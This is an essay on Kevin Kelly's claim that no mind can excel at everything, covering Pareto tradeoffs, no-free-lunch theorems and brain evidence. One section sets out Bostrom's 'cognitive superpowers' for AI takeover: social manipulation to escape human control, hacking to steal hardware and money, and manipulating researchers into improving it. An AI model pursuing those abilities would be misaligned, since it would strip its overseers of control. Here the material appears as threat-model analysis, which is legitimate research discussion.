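# Kevin Kelly's argument that no mind can excel at everything

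## What Kelly argued in 2017 and what he says now

Kevin Kelly's argument that no mind can excel at everything is an objection to the idea of superhuman artificial intelligence, a single AI that outdoes people at everything they do. By the mid-2010s, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates all thought that such a machine might come and that it might take over. Kelly thinks it will probably never exist. He argues from engineering that whatever people build or evolution produces gets good at some things by giving up others, and he sees no sign that minds are an exception.

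Kelly, born in 1952, was the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired* and co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. He made the argument in April 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay also posted on his blog, The Technium. According to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, the essay first appeared in the online publication Backchannel, and readers shared it widely.

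In the essay, Kelly identifies five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and answers each with what he calls a heresy. He argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

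### Why many dimensions are not enough

Kelly uses "dimension of cognition" to mean, roughly, one ability on which minds can be compared, such as arithmetic, memory for places or planning. His first heresy is that there are many such dimensions and that no single ranking of minds covers them all. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla, and points out that there is no scientific ranking of this kind.

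Even if he is right about that, one mind could still be ahead of another on every dimension, and we could then call it smarter without needing a single scale. For example, we could compare three laptops only on speed and battery life. A gaming laptop scores 100 on a speed test and runs for 8 hours. A travel laptop scores 60 and runs for 20 hours. A ten-year-old laptop scores 20 and runs for 4 hours. Neither the gaming laptop nor the travel laptop beats the other on both measures, but each beats the old one on both.

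That last relation is called Pareto dominance, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A dominates B if A is at least as good on every ability compared and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable designs that nobody can improve on one ability without losing on another. If the gaming laptop lies on the frontier, its maker can add battery life only by making it slower. This is a tradeoff, where gaining on one ability means losing on another. The old laptop lies well below the frontier, so its maker could improve both speed and battery life together.

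So the number of dimensions does not determine whether an AI could come to dominate people. To answer that question, Kelly needs tradeoffs, which he introduces under his second heading.

### The Swiss-army-knife passage

Kelly first concedes that people can imagine, "and even invent, a Swiss-army knife type of thinking", which would do many things passably but none of them very well. He then states what he calls an engineering maxim, which he applies to "all things made or born": "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He concludes that a big "do everything" mind can't do everything as well as specialized agents can. He thinks people who expect otherwise do so because they take their own minds to be general-purpose, and so suppose that thinking is exempt from this tradeoff.

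Two terms will be useful from here on. A specialist is a system built for one kind of task, and a generalist is a system built for many. With those in hand, it is possible to pull apart three claims that Kelly runs together:

1. No mind can reach the highest possible level on every ability at once.
2. A generalist cannot match the best specialist in each specialty.
3. No single AI will do everything humans do better than humans do it.

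The first two are in the passage just described. The third comes a little earlier, in the section on dimensions, where Kelly predicts that AIs will exceed people in many respects "but no one entity will do all we do better".

In these three claims, Kelly measures a mind against different standards. The first compares it with the best achievable level of each ability, the second with the best specialist that anyone has built or bred, and the third with people. Only the third would rule out a superhuman AI. An AI could fall short of perfection at everything, lose to a dedicated chess program at chess and to a dedicated route planner at planning routes, and still be better than people at everything people do. It would dominate us in the sense used for the laptops, and by slightly more than that sense requires, since Kelly's wording calls for a win on every count.

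Kelly himself uses this standard for the word "superhuman". He observes that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, although its memory is far beyond ours, because people do many things better than Google does. His second claim, that a general unit can't "outperform specialized functions", is ambiguous. He could mean that the generalist does worse than specialists in every specialty, or only in some. His next sentence, about not doing *everything* as well, fits the milder reading, which is also easier to defend.

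By the end of the essay, Kelly has turned the rule into a forecast that AIs "most likely won't be superhuman" and will instead be hundreds of new species of thinking, none of them general-purpose. He never writes out the step from the rule to the forecast. That step requires human minds to be already on or very near the frontier, so that no achievable design could beat them at every ability at once.

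The essay offers some support for that premise. Kelly describes human intelligence as a very specific type, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and would sit in a corner of any map of possible minds. If people are specialists, the second claim might mean that other minds can't surpass them at what they evolved to do, provided evolution has come close to the best possible mind for the job. Under his fourth heading, Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, but he leaves the question open.

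### The support he offers

Kelly relies mostly on examples. He writes that a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, though its other abilities are much weaker than ours. If he is right about the squirrel's memory, humans do not outperform squirrels at everything. That is good evidence that intelligence has many dimensions, but much weaker evidence for a tradeoff between them, because the example gives no reason to think that the squirrel's memory for places limits its other abilities, or that a mind with our abilities couldn't also remember the acorns.

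Kelly's examples from machines are the calculator, which he says is already "a genius in math", and search engines, which hold every word on six billion web pages. Both are specialists that beat people at one thing, so they are not evidence for or against a generalist that could someday beat people at everything. Kelly expects more such narrow minds, along with modes of thought that exist nowhere in nature, just as propellers and fixed wings gave us a kind of flight no bird uses.

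His best support for the third claim is an analogy with muscle. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution began, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, but Kelly points out that no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does. This was true in 2017, and it bears directly on the forecast without relying on the maxim. But it doesn't show why no such machine existed. Perhaps tradeoffs prevented it, or perhaps hardly anybody wanted one machine to do all these jobs when a factory could buy a separate machine for each.

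Kelly writes that he sees no evidence for a mind that maximizes every mode of thinking, but he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He adds that people have not yet invented enough varieties of mind to see the full space. At the end he says, "I could be wrong about these claims," and acknowledges that researchers might discover a universal metric for intelligence or find that intelligence is infinite in all directions. He considers some kind of AI singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, highly unlikely but puts its chance at "greater than zero." He compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but is no basis for planning cities. He agrees with the people he is arguing against that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours.

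An argument from missing evidence is open to revision when new minds turn up, and since 2017 a great many have.

### What Kelly has written since

Kelly still expects many AIs, with none ruling the others. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), which he wrote in November 2024 and posted on The Technium the following August, he insists on speaking of AIs in the plural, citing language models with different quirks, other systems that drive cars, and in time hundreds more "species" for very specialized tasks. He repeats that intelligence is not a ladder, and says AIs can go beyond humans only in the way that whale intelligence is beyond humans.

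In *Swarm Intelligence*, an October 2026 post on The Technium, Kelly imagines the world in fifty years and considers a vast web of small interacting minds more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". Some of those minds would be about as smart as an insect, and others would be mathematical geniuses. On Every's podcast *AI & I*, he described the rival view, that there is just one universal intelligence to make more of, as "possible, but I suspect that's wrong".

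Kelly has become less sure of the theory behind his argument. In 2017 he stated flatly that intelligence is not a single dimension. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, another Technium post, he calls it "very probable" that intelligence will turn out to be a compound of many elements, and he expects his own theory, like everyone else's, to prove profoundly wrong. By August 2026, in *Without a theory of intelligence*, he was writing that we don't know whether intelligence is one dimension or many. He hopes for a science that would do for minds what thermodynamics did for steam engines, and that would identify the tradeoffs he inferred from a maxim in 2017. It might show whether today's language models are at 1 percent or 90 percent of what a chip could physically support, and it might set limits on how smart anything can get.

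The largest concession is in *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), from early that year. Kelly divides human-like intelligence into three parts. Knowledge reasoning is the skill that language models get from reading nearly everything ever written, and he grants that it already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". World sense is a grasp of how physical things behave: that they bounce and flow, and that they don't vanish when someone looks away. He thinks AI has some of this, enough to drive Waymo's cars better than people drive, but too little for a flood of useful robots. Continuous learning is the ability to improve on the job from one's own mistakes, and this he calls absent; correct a chatbot today, he complains, and it has forgotten by the next conversation. (Whether AI still lacks world sense and continuous learning is a matter for the evidence on AI systems.)

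Kelly now describes an unsolved engineering problem rather than a tradeoff. He doesn't suggest that a model with a better grasp of the physical world would have to give up some of its book knowledge. Continuous learning needs a persistent memory, which is expensive to run, and he leaves open whether current neural networks can manage it or whether engineers will need new designs. But he writes as though somebody may well solve the problem, and he expects the next sudden jump in AI to come when somebody does. He still foresees plenty of partial and hybrid minds, because he thinks many jobs need only one or two of the three modes, but he gives no reason why one system could not have all three.

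Generalists now appear in Kelly's own writing. In 2017 he predicted that no AI would be general-purpose, but in his swarm of 2076, general-purpose AIs run corporate back offices alongside powerful specialists in mathematics and biology. In another Technium post that October, he complains that the current leading models are "generalists" that aim at everyone and land in the middle of the mainstream. In *Slop Style*, a few weeks later, he marvels at AI agents that turn scientific papers into music videos. By his count, this takes five kinds of expertise: science, composing, writing lyrics, choreography and cinematography. Very few people could even try it, and he calls it "a job for a superhuman". He doesn't say that the agent beats the best composer or the best cinematographer, but he admires its breadth. In 2017 he treated breadth as a weakness, using the example of a Swiss army knife, which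 does many jobs but isn't a good knife.

The second claim has survived best. In *New Units of Knowledge*, from November 2026, Kelly imagines that everyone has a personal AI, a "magic genie", and asks why anybody would use someone else's. He answers that other genies will have specialized, and so will be cheaper, faster or smarter in some way. A person's own genie will still do what they ask, "but at a greater cost, or a longer time, or inferior quality". This is the old rule with price and time added to the things a design can be good at. It is also a milder claim, since a generalist can still do the job, even if it takes longer and costs more. He adds that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. That is hard to dispute, but it compares one AI with all AIs, not with people.

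Kelly still holds the second claim, in this more commercial form. He presumably still expects the first to hold too, since he wants a theory of intelligence to give "a sense of its tradeoffs and limits". In these later posts he neither repeats nor retracts the third claim, the one that would rule out a superhuman AI. In September 2026 he told the writer Nils Gilman, who reports the conversation in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that a choice between heaven on earth and extinction, with nothing in between, "seems kind of silly to me". But someone could agree with him about that and still expect a single AI to overtake people at everything they do.

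## Theory: what tradeoffs rule out and what they allow

### A center fielder and a budget

In 2017 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the example of a baseball center fielder to answer Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. Playing center field takes many separate skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, Felten wrote that every major league center fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because they are far better at every component skill. This is an example of Pareto dominance. Felten added that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us. He expected machines to surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single date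 of overtaking.

The first reader to comment on the post thought the analogy begged the question. We mostly know the component skills of center fielding, and can measure a professional's against Felten's. We probably don't understand intelligence as well, but this doesn't help Kelly much, because his third claim depends on a list of intelligence's component skills as much as Felten's analogy does. And we can often compare results without knowing what skills produced them, just as somebody who knew nothing about throwing technique could still count the runs.

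A small model shows how one of Kelly's three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that minds have only three abilities, that each point of ability takes one unit of some resource, and that a human brain has 15 units. A human who scores 4, 5 and 6 has used all of them, and can improve at one ability only by getting worse at another. Another mind would need more than 15 units to beat that human on all three. With 15 units, it could score 7, 8 and 0, which beats the human on the first two abilities but loses on the third.

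An AI with 30 units can score (9, 10, 11) and beat the human on everything. A specialist that puts all 30 units into the first ability scores (30, 0, 0), far above the generalist AI's 9. No mind with 30 units can score (30, 30, 30). Kelly's first two claims are therefore true in this model, and his third is false. The AI doesn't need twice the human's units to win, because 18 are enough to score (5, 6, 7). If the human had wasted some units and scored only (3, 4, 5), an AI with the same 15 units could win on all three abilities.

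The model assumes that all abilities draw on one budget, that each point of ability takes the same number of units however many came before it, that this number is the same for brains and machines, and that combining abilities in one mind takes no extra units. Some of these simplifications favor the AI. If combining three abilities took 15 of its 30 units, it would only equal the human. The model also puts no ceiling on performance, though some real tasks have one. For example, nobody can beat a person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. One such task is enough to make Kelly's third claim literally true, but an AI that drew at tic-tac-toe and won at everything else would still dominate us.

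The model also favors Kelly by assuming that abilities never help each other, whereas learning to read presumably helps with learning history. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman took this pattern as evidence for one general ability behind them all. The pattern doesn't refute tradeoffs, though. If one person has 12 units and scores (4, 4, 4) while another has 18 and scores (6, 6, 6), their abilities rise together even though each person could gain a point in one ability only by losing a point in another. But then the size of the budget explains more of the difference between those two people than the tradeoff does.

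### What an AI would need to be dangerous

The mind that scored (7, 8, 0) had no more resources to divide among its abilities than the human did. It can still win a conflict that depends on its two strong abilities, even though the human is on the frontier. So the argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on Kelly's third claim being false. It requires only an AI that is far ahead in strategically relevant abilities, the ones that determine who gains power or wins a conflict.

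The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a list of these in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called them cognitive superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives six:

- intelligence amplification, with which an AI improves its own mind
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
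- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

The six abilities don't include folding laundry or walking. An AI might not need all six at the start, because it could use one to gain another. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. A member of the reading group suggested that an AI with enough social skill could get human researchers to improve it.

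The list is one philosopher's informed guess, and nobody has tested it. Bostrom opens the chapter by attributing humanity's dominance to mental faculties slightly better than other animals', a claim that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized in a review. One reader in the group wondered whether the advantage came from storing and passing on information rather than from general intelligence. If so, an AI might need to be good at working with others, or with copies of itself, as well as clever on its own.

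Kaura's blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds directly to Kelly, and also to a July 2017 essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kaura accepts that nobody can optimize everything, but argues that this doesn't prevent an AI from getting vastly better than people at the dangerous things in particular: "it's just not written anywhere in the rules". Brains also do a great deal that has no bearing on power, and a machine could sacrifice those abilities to get better at the dangerous ones.

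Kelly's second claim might still offer some comfort, because people could build a specialist to beat a dangerous generalist at each thing it tried. Kaura doubts that we would know which specialists to build against a mind whose plans we couldn't follow. A reader replied that if a mind has to be made of many specialized parts, engineers will probably improve it one part at a time, and progress will be slower and more spread out than in stories where one AI suddenly takes off. That seems right and is close to what Felten expected. It gives us reason to expect more warning, but it doesn't limit how good the machines eventually get.

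### Hoel and a scale for all minds

Hoel's essay, first posted on a personal blog and later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective, is the stronger version of Kelly's case. He thinks believers in superintelligence hold a "deistic" picture, where intelligence is a single variable that runs from rocks up to something like omniscience. He prefers an evolutionary picture, where each intelligence adapts to a small portion of all possible problems.

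Kelly doubted that anyone could rank minds on one scale. Hoel concedes that somebody already has, at least on paper. He points to the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, set out in their 2007 paper:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the mind they are scoring, which they call an agent, and μ is an environment, meaning any game, puzzle or situation that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth.

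Specialists do badly on this scale. Deep Blue, IBM's superb chess machine, scores almost nothing outside chess, and chess itself carries little weight because it is so complex. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. Hoel thinks every human would score low too, because we are terrible at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels on a TV screen that have the same color. Legg and Hutter are less sure. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, which carry most of the weight, but say it is hard to know how people would do in the rest.

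Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Different weights could reverse the order of a chess machine and a poker machine, but not that of Felten and a professional center fielder, because a mind that dominates another scores higher under any weights that count every environment.

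Legg and Hutter also give an example that comes close to proving Kelly's first claim. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. In a second version of the game, nobody is shot. The two games are identical until the player answers the thirteenth question, so no player can be sure of the best result in both. If doing well in each possible game counts as an ability, no mind can have every ability to the maximum degree. But this gives no reason to think people are near the best achievable score.

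### The no-free-lunch theorems

Hoel accepts that a superintelligence can be defined but denies that anyone can build one. He cites *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which considers algorithms that search a finite set of options for the best one. The paper proves that any two of them do equally well on average across all possible problems, provided both get the same number of distinct tries. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must therefore do worse on others. Averaged over all problems, a method that looks for a mountain's summit by walking uphill does no better than one that walks downhill or picks spots at random.

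Learning has theorems of the same kind, and a case with two items is enough to see how they work. Each item has the label yes or no. A learner sees the first label and has to guess the second. There are four possible labelings and only four rules for guessing:

| First label, second label | Guess the same | Guess the opposite | Always guess yes | Always guess no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
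| yes, no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| no, no | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule for guessing the second item's label from the first is right in two of the four possible labelings. If all four are equally likely, no rule does better than a coin flip. But suppose the items are two photographs taken a second apart, and the question is whether each has a cat in it. The labels might then match 90% of the time, so guessing "the same" would be right 90% of the time and guessing "the opposite" only 10%.

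The theorem still holds for the cat photographs, but its average gives worlds where cats vanish and reappear every second as much weight as worlds like ours. In that average, even people do no better than a coin flip. A reader of Hoel's essay remarked that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. By the same reasoning, they don't rule out a mind that is better than humans at a huge variety of problems.

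Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems people face certainly do not all come up equally often, and that an algorithm does well when it matches the ones that come up often. But they warned that it isn't enough for the world to have some structure, because the algorithm has to fit that particular structure. A defender of Hoel could argue from this that proteins have a different kind of structure from poker or English prose, so each needs its own specialist.

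Whether different fields share enough structure for one learner is an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they share a lot. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Nearly all possible data look like random noise. A random string of bits has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of having a description even 21 bits shorter than itself. Real data, however, have patterns that make them highly compressible, and Goldblum and colleagues showed that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns.

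In one experiment, researchers took tables of data of the kind used to predict airline delays or clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per entry, and gave the pictures to a network designed for images. Neighboring pixels were unrelated, so the design was poorly suited to the task, but the network still learned well. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas. Even untrained networks with random settings gave higher probability to simple sequences.

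So the theorems allow one learner to be good at many things, but they don't show that it will match the best specialist in each. A network built for airline tables might have done better than the one built for pictures, and Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, fail at some simple problems with recursive structure. This evidence is consistent with Kelly's second claim. The theorems don't support his third, because they don't compare machines with people.

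Hoel rests his case on a broad "No Free Lunch principle" rather than on the mathematical proofs, which he treats as one instance of it and says are limited by their assumptions. The principle, which he applies to evolution, learning and engineering, is that adapting a brain or network to do one thing makes it worse at something else. As evidence he cites how hard it was to get a network trained on one task to do another, and an experiment in which no simple game-playing program did well across a set of computer games. He also argues by analogy that no organism could be the fittest in every environment.

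This claim describes a tendency, and it needs evidence about actual brains and machines. Even if it is right, Hoel's conclusions tend to be weaker than he needs. He writes that no buildable system can perform all functions "perfectly", which is Kelly's first claim, and that specialists will outcompete a generalist, which is Kelly's second. The reader who brought up the lizards compared such limits to the speed of light, which hasn't stopped people from building machines that are very fast by human standards.

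In a later postscript, Hoel stands by the principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. He had expected that AI systems would have to switch between separate modules to do well at many tasks, but he acknowledges that single systems now manage without this, and he now expects to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime. This is a big concession, because an AI that equals people at everything would need only slightly more resources to beat them at everything, unless people happen to be right at the limit.

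### Is anyone's intelligence general?

The argument came up again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and gave chess as an example of something at which "we suck". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

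Hassabis conceded the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he maintained that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealized computers that can run any program, and that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess.

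LeCun and three coauthors reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if brains are Turing machines in principle, their time, memory and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Our intelligence seems general to us because we can't see our blind spots. Humans are bad at chess, and Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good only compared with other humans.

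Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality in machines by citing the no-free-lunch theorems and adding that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That rules out being good at literally everything, but people do a finite number of things, and a system with enough energy could cover them all. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence ask only for human breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues usually object that human breadth isn't really "general", but they don't say that such a machine is impossible. Much of the disagreement is over the word "general". Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there have concluded that current language models already qualify as general intelligence by reasonable standards.

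The more substantial argument is that tasks can interfere with each other. Training a network on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity or require conflicting changes to the network. So Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will match a specialist in protein folding. They make an exception for a system that develops specialized parts internally. This is a large exception, because Kelly's third claim is about what one entity can do, however many parts it has.

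They want researchers to build "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning some useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills, without requiring it to have mastered every human task at once. Kelly's third claim could still technically be true in a world with such systems, because no single copy would beat people at everything. The copy that had learned to run a company might be hopeless at plumbing, but a plumber looking for work would still have to compete with another copy that had learned plumbing.

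## Evidence from brains and evolution

Kelly applied his rule to everything "made or born", so evolved animals ought to obey it too. In the same 2017 essay on The Technium, he asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Biologists have good evidence that evolution involves tradeoffs, but this doesn't show that people are near the limit of what a mind could do.

### Tradeoffs in bodies and brains

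The clearest tradeoffs are in bodies. *ParTIpy*, a paper on software for studying biological tradeoffs, gives a classical example in the finch's beak, which can't be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking insects. A team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel worked out what pattern such tradeoffs should leave in measurements of animals. If an animal gets worse at a task the more its body differs from the ideal for that task, natural selection should leave only bodies on the Pareto frontier, which can't get better at one task without getting worse at another. With two tasks, species should lie along a line between the two ideals, and with three, within a triangle.

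Darwin's finches fit this prediction. The measurements cover five traits of beak and body, but 99% of the variation lies on a plane, where the species form a triangle. Specialists are near the corners. The cactus finch probes for insects and nectar with its long beak, the large ground finch crushes big hard seeds, and the small ground finch eats small soft ones. Species in the middle do some of each. The biologist Pim Edelaar questioned how the team had tested its theory, and Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2013) replied in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality"*. The finches' diets make a tradeoff the natural explanation for the triangle, though triangles can have other causes.

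The team's data on rodent teeth show why such a pattern gives little evidence about overall limits. In 29 species, the relative sizes of the three molars fall roughly on a line, with plant eaters at one end and meat eaters at the other. The line describes how rodents divide their tooth area among the molars. It doesn't show how large that area can be, because a rodent with all three molars twice as large would sit at the same point.

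Brains also have to economize, because long connections take material and energy. *Brain Networks*, the slides for a talk by Bullmore (2011), gives figures for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 277 mapped neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its network reaches 40% of the maximum efficiency for 4% of the maximum connection cost. High efficiency means that a signal needs few steps to get from one neuron to another. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* describes an attempt to reconstruct the worm's network and a macaque's from only two goals, short wiring and few steps. The reconstructions matched several features of the real networks, including the rough positions of some hubs. This evidence shows a tradeoff between performance and the use of material and energy, but it doesn't show that a brain has to lose one ability to gain another.

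Attempts to improve human and animal minds offer some evidence for Kelly's argument. Mice with extra receptors of one kind in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, remember better. The change seems simple, yet biologists know of no wild population that has it, which suggests that it has some disadvantage. Drugs that sharpen attention have mixed effects. In one experiment, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who did poorly on a word-association task and hurt those who did well. People need enough focus to keep at a good approach, but not so much that they stick with a bad one.

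Strong abilities sometimes come with particular weaknesses. People with a high working-memory capacity, who can keep more in mind at once, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who complained that he was bad at remembering faces. Each change of expression made a face look different to him. One man's case can't establish a general rule, but remembering every detail could plausibly make it harder to recognize what stays the same.

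In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the anthropologist John Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, argues that any mental program that helps with one kind of problem "makes you stupid about others". Brains are small and the universe is huge, so evolution favored shortcuts that work well in one domain, such as judging how objects move or reading faces, by ignoring nearly everything else. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence.

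But Tooby also explains how to get around his own law. A brain can bundle many "idiot savants" together, and as it adds more, the area where the bundle is smart grows and the area where it is stupid shrinks, though never to nothing. The brain must then know when to use each program and translate between programs that store information in different forms. The programs can also conflict. Halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, Tooby once found his terror of falling at odds with his need to get to safety. Still, he thinks evolution has tried only a tiny part of all possible programs, and expects engineers to build many more. His law is a reason to doubt that one simple method will do everything, but his essay doesn't rule out a bundle of programs that is better than people at everything people do.

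### Abilities that rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, which is the opposite of what we might expect if gains in one ability usually came at the expense of others. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, analyzed data from 29,004 British adults aged 44 to 81, though not everyone took every test. In the four tests, participants completed visual patterns, matched symbols to digits, answered verbal and numerical questions, and switched quickly between numbers and letters. Scores on each test correlated with scores on the others at 0.30 to 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

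A single general factor accounted for a third of the variation in scores, less than the 40% or more that Cox and colleagues had predicted. Their tests were short, which tends to weaken correlations. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40–60% as the typical range for intelligence tests. Between single questions, though, *g versus c* notes that low, zero and even negative correlations are common. Correlations can also change over time. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria, test scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between abilities weakened.

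As the budget model showed, these correlations are compatible with tradeoffs inside each person. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one possible explanation that the model left out, which is that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. If so, improving a shared process would improve several abilities together, and the others would not have to get worse.

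Savants, people with a spectacular skill who are often disabled in other ways, are harder to interpret. According to Kaura's reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Hoel cited them as evidence for tradeoffs. Researchers have also produced savant-like skills in healthy volunteers by using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in parts of the brain, which fits the idea that ordinary thinking interferes with those skills. But Kaura points out that some savants function well generally, which shouldn't happen if the skill required losing other abilities. An injury or unusual development might instead have pushed the brain into a better arrangement that evolution, which works by small steps, had never reached.

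Both readings could be right, each about different savants. Those who function well matter more to Kelly's argument, because even a few of them would show that an extraordinary skill doesn't always require a serious loss elsewhere. They wouldn't rule out a small loss, which might go unnoticed.

A machine might also be able to make some tradeoffs temporary. If a very good memory interferes with creative thinking, a person can't turn it down for an afternoon to be more creative. Kaura suggests that an AI could switch such styles of thinking on and off, or adjust how they interact, to suit the task.

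### How far people are from the limits

Even if a tradeoff is real, its existence does not establish where the frontier is. Kaura thinks people are far from it and lists several constraints on human intelligence that come from being an animal. Other research supports most of the list, with some qualifications.

The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Annual Research Review*, a review of how brain networks develop. An animal has to get that energy from food every day. Energy also limits the design of single neurons. Larger neurons carry signals faster and more reliably but use more energy, according to *Solving difficult problems creatively*.

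A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The usual explanation for why the pelvis hasn't evolved to be wider is that walking upright favors a narrow one. This limits adult brains only indirectly, since the brain roughly triples in size after birth. It is also unclear how much a bigger brain would help. In the British data, the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276, so volume accounted for less than 8% of the differences in intelligence.

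**Noise.** Neurons send signals along fibers called axons, which have tiny channels that open and close to let charged particles through. The channels sometimes open at random. This hardly matters in a thick axon, but in a very thin one a single channel can set off a false signal. The neuroscientists Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin studied this problem at Cambridge. *Role of noise in neurons* (2007) gives the average width of axons in the cortex as 0.3 micrometers, thin enough to fit up to 4 kilometers of them into a cubic millimeter. According to *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, axons stop being reliable at about 0.1 micrometers, so evolution could make the average axon about three times thinner at most. Noise would be a problem well before that. In the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, axons conducted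 signals reliably only above 0.5 micrometers. As far as noise is concerned, Kelly's suggestion that we are near a maximum is quite plausible for brains made of neurons.

Thinner axons carry signals more slowly. The fastest nerve fibers carry them at about 120 meters per second, while thin, uninsulated fibers manage about 1 meter per second or less. Signals in circuit boards and optical fiber travel at roughly 150 to 200 million meters per second, more than a million times faster than in the fastest nerve. Even at the nerve's top speed, a signal takes over a millisecond to cross 15 centimeters of brain. In one millisecond, a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers, so a machine can be far bigger than a skull without its parts communicating more slowly.

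Evolution favored traits that helped people have children, and in a group, being likeable sometimes helps more with that than being right. Kaura argues that selection for social success shaped our minds at the expense of general reasoning. This is the hardest item on the list to test, and social competition may also have made people smarter, which partly counts against the argument. Social competition might even have brought us fairly close to the best achievable level in persuasion, one of the strategically relevant abilities.

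Chips have their own limits, including heat and the speed of light, and noise is a problem for very small transistors too. But chips don't have to pass through a birth canal or find food, and nothing suggests that their limits coincide with ours. At most, the biological evidence suggests that humans are near the best that evolution could do with neurons on a primate's diet. Kelly's rule covers both made and born things, but the two can have different frontiers.

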